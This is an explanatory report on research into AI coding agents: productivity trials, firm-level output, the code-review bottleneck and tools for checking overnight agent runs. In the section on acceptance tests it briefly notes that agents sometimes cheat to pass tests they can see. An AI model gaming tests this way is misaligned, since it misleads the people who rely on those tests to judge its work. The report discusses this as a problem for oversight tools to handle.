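*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study of 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed real bugs and features from their own open-source projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

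Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but earlier laboratory studies had found that AI cut the time by 21% and 56%. In one of those studies, people built a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass, so they had little to review.

The 19% figure includes most of the time spent on checking. Developers reported the time they spent on each task before and after a colleague reviewed the pull request, including time spent writing prompts, reading the AI's output and making the changes the colleague asked for. The figure leaves out the colleague's time and any repairs after the merge. These omissions probably made little difference, because the projects had strict standards and the pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI.

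Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers using early-2025 AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than those working without it. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes. Even without that checking, the task would take 108 minutes, 8 more than by hand.

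The developers were also unusually hard to help. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues point out that their result is consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial's speed result is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are more than a year and a half old and agents now do far more of the work.

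### Slower developers who felt faster

The trial also found that people overestimated how much time AI would save, and this finding has held up better than the other. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

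The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

Some of the developers said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker. Developers may also overestimate the saving because they remember the typical task. In the bookshop example, four tasks out of five take 120 minutes, half as long as by hand, and the fifth takes 360. A developer who thinks of a typical task will report that AI halves the time, though the average saving is 30%. If half the tasks went wrong, the successful ones would still take 120 minutes each, but the average saving would be zero. The trial didn't test this explanation.

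Overconfidence in AI can slow developers down, because those who expect it to help will use it even on tasks where it doesn't. Becker and colleagues list this among the five most likely causes of the slowdown.

The wider literature has a similar gap between felt and measured gains. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. Findings based on opinion were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave many more neutral and negative results. Developers may notice benefits that timing doesn't capture, such as being less tired at the end of the day, but a team can't rely on their impressions to work out how much time it saves.

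### Why the second trial gave a weak signal

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They contributed data on more than 800 tasks, with AI use again allowed or disallowed at random.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

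The developers recorded their own time on each task. METR doesn't specify whether they included time spent on changes after review, as developers did in 2025, and the trial didn't measure how much repair the code needed later.

METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. By late 2025, more developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

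Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for an average of 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, even with perfect timekeeping.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Tracking time became harder too, because developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while the agent was running, and it isn't obvious how to divide those minutes between tasks.

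METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told it. That is reasonable, but developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster. In the 2025 trial, many kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. Some participants in the second trial also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. If the AI-assisted work was worse, developers would spend some of the time saved on fixing it later.

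METR is considering other designs, such as running shorter trials with higher pay or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise.

### Estimates from finished work

When few people will work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long their finished work would have taken by hand. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

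METR's measure of time spent is the weak point for estimating net time saved. METR split the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. If a developer asks for a change at 9:00, reads the result without typing and replies at 9:45, the method counts 20 minutes. It includes quick checks between messages but misses much of a long review and all review by colleagues. It includes later repairs only if the same person made them through Claude Code in the same month, and only in windows with a typed message.

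The estimates of time without AI are probably too high as well. The model excluded work the user had rejected, but it tended to count work as successful when the user left a session without complaining. It also couldn't detect when a later session undid earlier work. When METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually higher.

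METR therefore treats the figures as a soft upper bound. When several of the staff estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the method's figure. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, people's impressions were too optimistic. But that trial measured speed-up against work done without AI, and the transcript study had no such comparison.

The person with the highest figure had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. This supports the optimists' case, because METR's 2025 trial compared tasks one at a time and such a design may not detect all the time someone saves by supervising several agents at once. But each extra agent also produces more work to check, which this method counts poorly.

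Epoch AI used a similar approach on OpenAI's public Codex project. Epoch had three language models estimate how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed for each merged pull request without AI, and took the middle estimate. It then added up these hours by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

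The 2% is only two days out of 101, so it is an unreliable starting point. In the following quarter, the share was 0.7% of 422 working days, which makes the later rise look even steeper. But three-quarters of the days in the latest quarter contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three estimates for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest.

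Epoch's figure excludes the time people spent instructing, reviewing and repairing, because the study didn't measure how long the contributors worked. Later repairs can even raise the figure, because when an agent introduces a fault and another pull request fixes it, both usually add to the hours of work the contributors appear to have done. Epoch describes the estimates as only an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

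### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The survey relied on respondents' estimates rather than timed work. One of its questions about value asked how long it would have taken to deliver last month's work, or something equally valuable, without AI. An honest answer would account for the respondent's own reviewing and repairing that month, but not for colleagues' time or time lost to faults that turned up later. The threefold speed figure therefore includes review only to the extent that respondents remembered to count it.

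METR gives several reasons to be cautious about the gains reported in the survey. In its 2025 trial, people overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may be better calibrated or may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

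The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the sacrifice was hypothetical and employers get most of the benefit. Still, it suggests people weren't just picking a flattering number.

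Respondents estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat the newer 2-fold and 3-fold estimates as measurements.

### Cheap tasks change what people work on

When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, and it becomes less clear what "time saved" means. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. AI makes the pull requests twice as fast but doesn't affect the documents.

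| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time per pull request | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.33 times as productive at the *old tasks*. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so the engineer is 1.5 times as productive at the *new tasks*. The gain in value lies between the two. It is 1.41 if the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so that each is worth more when there are more of the other.

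The three figures are close here because AI only doubled the speed of one task. If AI instead cut the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gain would be 1.67 times for the old tasks, 2.24 times in value and 3 times for the new tasks. Someone could quote any of the three as the speed-up from AI.

In the bookshop, the developer might ask an agent for a page of charts showing how customers use discount codes. The work takes one hour of human time with the agent and would have taken six hours by hand. Nobody would have spent six hours on those charts, so instead of saving five hours, the shop has spent one hour on something that may or may not be worth it. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them quick.

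Tasks that developers wouldn't have done without AI seem to be common. Anthropic's survey of its own staff, which METR cites in its transcript study, found that 27% of Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise. METR also examined eight pull requests by one of its staff, and work that this person wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

The transcript study and Epoch's analysis both measure new tasks, so their figures should be near the top of the range. METR's trials are harder to place. Developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't choose tasks to suit the tool. But they were already used to having AI and may have picked different tasks than they would have a few years earlier.

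One argument for the larger numbers is that a measure based on old tasks leaves out features that were too expensive to build last year but may be very useful. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. The square-root formula gives a similar answer, since eight times as many pull requests and the same number of documents would make a day about 2.8 times as valuable. Both calculations assume that a line of code is worth about as much as before.

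They also assume that people know which tasks AI speeds up. METR notes that people choose tasks by the speed-up they perceive, which may differ from the actual one. If developers shift their time to tasks that AI only seems to speed up, the order of the three measures can reverse, and the new mix of tasks may show a smaller gain than the old one.

### A newer model against an older one

Giving everyone the same task and varying only the model avoids both task substitution and people's reluctance to work by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

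People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is about 45% less human time. The two models were released four months apart.

The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 gave no advantage on this task, Fable 5 would cut the time by 45%. If Opus 4.6 made people take 20% longer than they would have alone, Fable 5 would still cut the time by about a third. Multiplying the 1.8 by the results of METR's earlier trials would be wrong, because the tasks, participants and models were all different.

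The eight hours covered active human work, including any checking participants did along the way, but not repairs after the session. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can time a script before and after a change. A better model may save less time on work where a person still has to read the code and think about what customers will get.

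## Do firms ship more software when they use coding agents?

If an agent helps the bookshop's developer finish the discount-code feature in half the time, customers may still wait just as long for it, because someone has to approve the code and put it on the live site. Researchers therefore have to count finished work, such as released versions or completed tasks, to learn whether agents lead to more finished software. Two large studies did this in 2026, one of individual developers and one of firms. In both, finished work grew much less than the amount of code.

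### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used Microsoft's records to see who had started using GitHub Copilot. For Claude Code and Codex, they used traces in public projects. Their final measure was the *release*, a packaged version of a program with a version number and a list of changes.

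The researchers used a *matched event study*, which tracks output week by week before and after an event, in this case a developer's first use of a tool. They paired each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, who had opened a pull request on the matching day. They compared how much each person's output changed from their own earlier average. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

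| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

The best-known figures, 741% more code and 20% more releases, are for agents that a developer supervises as they work. Some summaries, including Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), attribute them to autonomous agents.

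The paper's abstract reports the sums of the columns, 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The commit total includes autonomous agents, but the release total is only 10% plus 20%, because the researchers couldn't isolate what autonomous agents contributed to releases. Many of the developers behind the 20% also used autonomous agents, so that figure may include some releases those agents made possible. The study has no separate release figure for autonomous agents, the kind someone would leave running overnight.

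The gain in releases also varied by tool, from 29% for people who adopted Claude Code to about 1% for users of GitHub's supervised agent and close to zero for Codex users. Different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the products.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. A project that publishes a new version every month will probably keep doing so even if each version contains twice as many features. The researchers measured gains relative to each person's own past, so they had to drop anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption. That removed most of the sample, including any developer who published a first program thanks to an agent. Because of both problems, the true gain could be larger than 20%.

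### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a bottleneck model. Software passes through the six stages in the table, and each stage combines the output of the one before with further effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what goes into a release. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by:

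G = (w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

The weight w measures how much the stage depends on what it receives. If w is 0.5, code and human effort count equally, so 1% more of either raises output by about half a percent. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how well code and human effort can replace each other. If s is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. If s is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of human effort.

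The researchers estimate s at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If the bookshop's agent doubles the amount of code and the developer puts in the same effort as before, then with equal weights:

G = (0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21

Output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so output can't rise by more than about 26% however much the agent writes.

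| Code multiplied by | s = 0.25, w = 0.5 | s = 0.25, w = 0.75 | s = 0.5, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +21% | +43% | +33% |
| 10 | +26% | +59% | +82% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% | +100% |

The middle column uses the weight that fits the data best, 0.75. With this weight, the maximum gain is 59% for a single step. Code goes through five steps before release, and applying the formula five times reduces the maximum to about 9%. Agents that work alongside developers have already exceeded that, with a gain of 20%. If the model is right, they must also be helping with later stages such as preparing pull requests, which the researchers also conclude from their data.

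The exact limits are weakly supported. Demirer and colleagues fitted s and w to five data points, all from autocomplete in 2022, and they call the exercise suggestive. The model also holds human effort fixed at every stage, but firms can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

In a post also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a computer scientist who blogs as muratbuffalo objects that programming isn't a production line and applies Amdahl's law instead. Under this standard computing formula, if a share P of the work can be sped up, the whole job can get at most 1/(1 − P) times faster. The study's figures for commits and releases imply a P of about 35% for every generation of tools, and so a maximum gain of about 53%. Two simple models of the same data give limits of 9% and 53%. Both imply that speeding up only the coding soon brings little further gain, but neither can predict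 how many more releases agents will eventually produce.

### More apps, but no more use

Releases on GitHub may never reach a user, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google's store had been shrinking for years, then recovered from about 42,000 new apps a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. The number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled, though that growth began in 2024, before agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

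People didn't use new apps more in total, as measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. These totals were roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer that the extra apps did little for consumers, even those with unusual tastes. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have received at least ten ratings. The share may have fallen because the apps are worse on average, or because people have no more time than before to discover new ones, and the data can't show which.

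App store counts also leave out most of the software that firms build. They would not include discount codes on the bookshop's website or the software that a bank or hospital writes for its own staff.

### What happened inside firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, meetings and the progress of tasks.

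They measured finished work by resolved *issues* in Jira, a program teams use to list their tasks. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. A single issue, such as "Add discount codes", can take several pull requests.

After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The numbers of resolved issues and completed projects didn't rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. The researchers also couldn't attribute any significant change in employment to AI, so firms don't seem to have used agents to do the same work with fewer engineers.

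Agents could have led teams to put more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain. To check for this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. If so, reviewers were probably dealing with weaker first drafts as well as a longer queue.

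### The November update

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms, and the results were somewhat more positive. Woodruff (2026) gives the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After firms adopted agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
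| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the 12% that the August version treated as the upper limit. Better models in the added months may explain this, but the set of firms also changed. Either way, finished work probably grew, though by much less than code did, so "no more finished work" is no longer a safe summary of the study. The figures imply that firms now need about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolve.

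Firms moved people to review, where work was waiting. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, however, a growing share of changes went without human review, so firms evidently differ. Woodruff also points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

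### What the two designs can show about cause

Neither study assigned agents at random. Developers often adopt a new tool when they start a busy project, and a careless comparison would attribute the extra work to the tool. Demirer and colleagues tried to remove this bias by requiring the comparison developers to be active on the matching day. They then ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%, part of which may be a genuine effect of Docker. Even if the whole 23% were bias, it would explain only a fraction of the 109% rise for agents.

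Taking the comparison group from a year earlier keeps out people who were using agents undetected. But it also counts anything else that made developers busier during 2025 as an effect of the tool. Two of the three researchers are also paid consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although the mixed results do little to promote its products.

Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted agents early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. They assume that the firms would have followed similar paths without agents, and argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks and legal approval take. Many engineers at an adopting firm may rarely use the agents, so the estimates should be lower than the effect on a frequent user. But whole-firm totals also include effects on colleagues. If one developer's agent fills another developer's review queue, the firm's figures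 reflect both the extra pull requests and the time lost to reviewing them, whereas the GitHub study could count the pull requests but miss the lost time.

The firm study is also the only one of the two to observe the bottleneck directly. Demirer and colleagues inferred a bottleneck from how gains shrank between stages. A shortage of reviewers could explain the shrinkage, but so could fixed release dates.

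Changes in approval rules make the firm results harder to interpret. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Pipeline Mag cites another interview, about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at a junior colleague's work about once a week. When a firm adopts agents and tightens its rules in the same months, the study counts the added delay as an effect of the agents. That is fair if the agents' mistakes led to the rule. But a manager can relax a rule in a day, so the delay doesn't measure how long a careful review has to take.

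Some valuable work doesn't show up in either study's final count. Jellyfish, commenting on a preliminary version of the Harvard paper, suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing, more thorough reviews or tidying up old code. This work doesn't necessarily close an issue or produce a release. The bookshop's page of discount charts might never have had an issue opened for it.

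A little evidence suggests that engineers have not moved to higher-level work that the counts miss. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million Jira issues by type. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were mainly coding that needed little knowledge of the company. That share rose by one percentage point after firms adopted AI, whereas a shift towards planning and coordination would have lowered it. The analysis covers only interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor, and does not measure whether engineers did the same kinds of task more thoroughly.

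### The optimists' case

Some studies have found much larger gains in the work that teams merge. Jellyfish and OpenAI analysed millions of pull requests from more than 500 companies. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports that full adoption of AI coding tools was associated with 113% more pull requests per person, and that those written with AI were 18% larger. A higher share of them fixed bugs, but Jellyfish saw no comparable rise in *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, usually after a serious problem. In a University of Chicago study described by LeadDev, companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than others, and their revert rates were no higher.

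These are good signs, though the 113% is a correlation. In Chen and Stratton's before-and-after comparison, which also uses Jellyfish data, pull requests rose by 23 to 36%. Part of the difference must come from comparing full adoption with the partial adoption typical of a whole firm. Some of it is probably because companies that were already speeding up also adopted AI sooner. A pull request is still an intermediate product. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automatic checks on new code, showing that activity rose by 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell by 7% at the median team.

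Gains have grown with each generation of tools, which is a better argument for optimism. Releases rose 10% after developers adopted autocomplete, and a further 20% after they adopted agents that work alongside them. In the Harvard data, earlier assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues, while the latest estimate for agents is a 13.7% increase.

Better models seem to explain part of the growth. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits stabilized during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout, showed no such rise. If practice were the main cause, autocomplete users should have improved too, though people may take longer to learn to use agents. Several newer models have since replaced Opus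 4.5, and the GitHub data on developers end in March 2026, so the study can't show the effect of current models.

Firms may also need time to adapt. The company with the doubling target reached it only in the tenth month. Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that software may be on the falling part of a "productivity J-curve". When firms adopt a major new technology, they first spend time and money on reorganising, which lowers measured productivity before the benefits appear. Electricity and computers are the usual examples. In the GitHub study, the gain in releases grew gradually after adoption, which is consistent with finished software lagging behind code.

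### A lasting limit or a temporary one?

People can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result. Researchers could test it by tracking whether the firms that adopted agents first resolve more issues per pull request as they gain experience. If they do, and the improvement doesn't coincide with new models, the firms are learning. If the improvement comes in jumps when new models appear, the models are causing it. If the ratio stays low for years despite more experience and new models, the limit is probably lasting.

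Woodruff reports a five-year simulation by Chen and Stratton in which growth in software output depends heavily on whether review gets faster. If review stays at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%.

So far, AI reviewers haven't removed the review bottleneck. About 79% of the firms in the Harvard data have adopted them, but people still do most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, of whom 82% had used AI for reviews. Those who used it more didn't find reviewing any easier. The tools may still help, because the interviews suggest that people turn to them when they already have too much to review. A firm could get a clearer answer by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams. It would have to measure both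 the time to approval and the faults that turn up months later, since a team can approve changes faster by reading less.

A better reason to expect a lasting limit is that reviewers need to know the code. In the Harvard data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with it. A firm can hire more engineers in a few months, but they can't review a payment system properly until they have learned how it works. If agents write most of the code, fewer people will learn it by writing it, so the number of capable reviewers could shrink. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes Demirer as saying that AI can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That would include chasing an approval or summarising a meeting, but not work that requires knowing why the bookshop has always refunded the list price.

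Review may also be only the first limit that firms reach. If a company relaxed its approval rules for low-risk changes and the review queue disappeared, but it still resolved no more issues than before, something else would be limiting it. In a small business, that could easily be the person who decides what to build. An agent may be able to write five versions of the discount feature by morning, but none can go live until the owner decides whether customers may combine discount codes.

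## What makes long runs easier to check and trust?

Before the run, the bookshop's owner can decide in a minute whether customers may combine discount codes. If the owner doesn't, the agent guesses, and by morning it has built other code on that guess. Once the feature is live, customers pay prices based on the guess. Each stage of a run has remedies, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

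| Remedy | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that lists open choices | Mostly practitioners' advice | The owner's time before the run |
| Acceptance tests from someone other than the agent | Indirect experiments | Working out the examples |
| Aporia, which records decisions | A user study with 14 programmers | Answering many questions |
| Hedwig, which learns when to ask | A small simulation | Needless interruptions |
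| Mutation testing | Experiments on agents' tests | Computer time |
| An agent that looks for inputs that break the code | A large experiment on contest programs | Confirming what it finds |
| A second model | Several experiments with mixed results | Another run |
| Machine-checked proofs | Experiments on single functions | A precise specification |
| A closing decision report | None yet | A few minutes' reading |

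### Settling choices before the run

Many coding agents can write a plan and wait for approval before they change any code. But people often approve plans without taking in the decisions they contain. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* cites research in which programmers struggled to check an agent's code against such plans. A plan for the discount codes might run to two pages, with the tax rule in the middle of a paragraph, and the easiest response is to accept the whole plan.

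A better plan would start with the choices still open after the agent has read the project, each written as a question with its possible answers. Experiments with agents that ask questions show that answers help them, but no trial seems to have compared a list of choices with an ordinary plan in long runs.

A developer can also turn a few of the owner's worked examples, such as "a €100 order with a €10 code costs €108", into acceptance tests. In a tool called TiCoder, a model proposes test cases and the user confirms or rejects each one, so the owner wouldn't have to think of the examples. An owner who saw "a €100 order with a €10 code costs €110" could spot the tax mistake in seconds.

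The evidence for outside tests is indirect. In Chen, Tao and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with correct tests than with tests it wrote itself, but the correct tests came with the benchmark, not from a customer. Keeping some examples hidden from the agent also makes sense, because agents sometimes cheat to pass tests they can see.

### Aporia: a record for every decision

Aporia, a research tool from April 2026, is designed to raise choices the programmer hasn't considered. The programmer types a goal, and an agent reads the project and asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time. For the bookshop, one might be "Should customers be able to combine discount codes?" Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code.

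Aporia saves each answer in a list called the Decision Bank, where the programmer can change it or add decisions that no question covered. A second agent writes a set of tests for each decision. Once the programmer is satisfied with the list, a third agent writes the code and runs the tests. Anyone who later wonders why the shop allows only one code per order can trace the test for that rule back to the decision.

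In the user study, 14 programmers each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks involved adding features to a system for managing conference papers, such as rules for who could see which details of a paper. The programmers made about three times as many decisions themselves with Aporia as with Claude Code.

They also had a more accurate idea of what they had built. Afterwards, they described the rules it followed, without access to the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of these rules conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users couldn't see anything, but anyone could open the papers.

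The measure closest to unflagged decisions was the number of rules in the finished code that the participant didn't mention. It averaged 1.7 with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

Participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 and the tests 3.3. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests, and some found them too long. People seem much more willing to read a short list of decisions than the tests that check them.

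The questions didn't measurably increase mental effort, though some were irrelevant or too obvious. One participant admitted clicking "yes" on some without much thought. Several participants would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits. The study included no long runs, but Aporia asks its questions before it writes the code, so an owner could answer them in the evening and leave the agent to work overnight.

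### Hedwig: learning when to involve the developer

Some choices come up only during the work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end. In the paper's own survey of 21 software engineers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

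Hedwig, a coding agent released in May 2026, tries to learn how often a particular developer wants to be consulted. It has two kinds of rules. The harness enforces hard limits, such as never editing a live shop's settings, regardless of what the model proposes. Softer preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible, go into the model's prompt when they are relevant.

For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar ones. In the published demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but Hedwig listed them for later inspection. Anything below 0.20 stopped the run until the developer answered. Each answer adjusts the scoring.

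Hedwig's creators haven't run a user study. They tested it on two small tasks with invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. A language model judged that four of the 11 changes needed the cautious developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. The researchers ran each version only once, and Hedwig started with a history of decisions that Claude Code didn't have.

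Learning from approvals is risky because people often approve things out of habit. Hedwig asks for approval less often once a developer has approved at least 90% of actions, but Claude Code users already approve more than 90% of permission prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which may help. It doesn't yet consider how hard a change would be to reverse, which matters a great deal when the developer is asleep. Its middle category is probably the most useful for overnight runs, because the agent keeps working and the developer gets a list in the morning.

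### Mutation testing: planting faults on purpose

After the run, the owner needs to know whether the tests would have noticed a mistake. *Mutation testing* can answer this by planting faults in the code. Here is a three-line function that applies a discount before 20% tax:

```
def total(price, discount):
    reduced = price - discount
    return reduced * 1.2
```

Suppose a mutation tool changes the minus sign to a plus. A test for a €100 order without a discount code runs every line but still passes, because adding zero gives the same result as subtracting it. A test with a €10 discount catches the fault, because the result is €132 instead of the expected €108.

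The *mutation score* is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. It doesn't show whether the rule is right, because the agent's mistaken test for €110 would catch a changed sign just as well as a correct test would.

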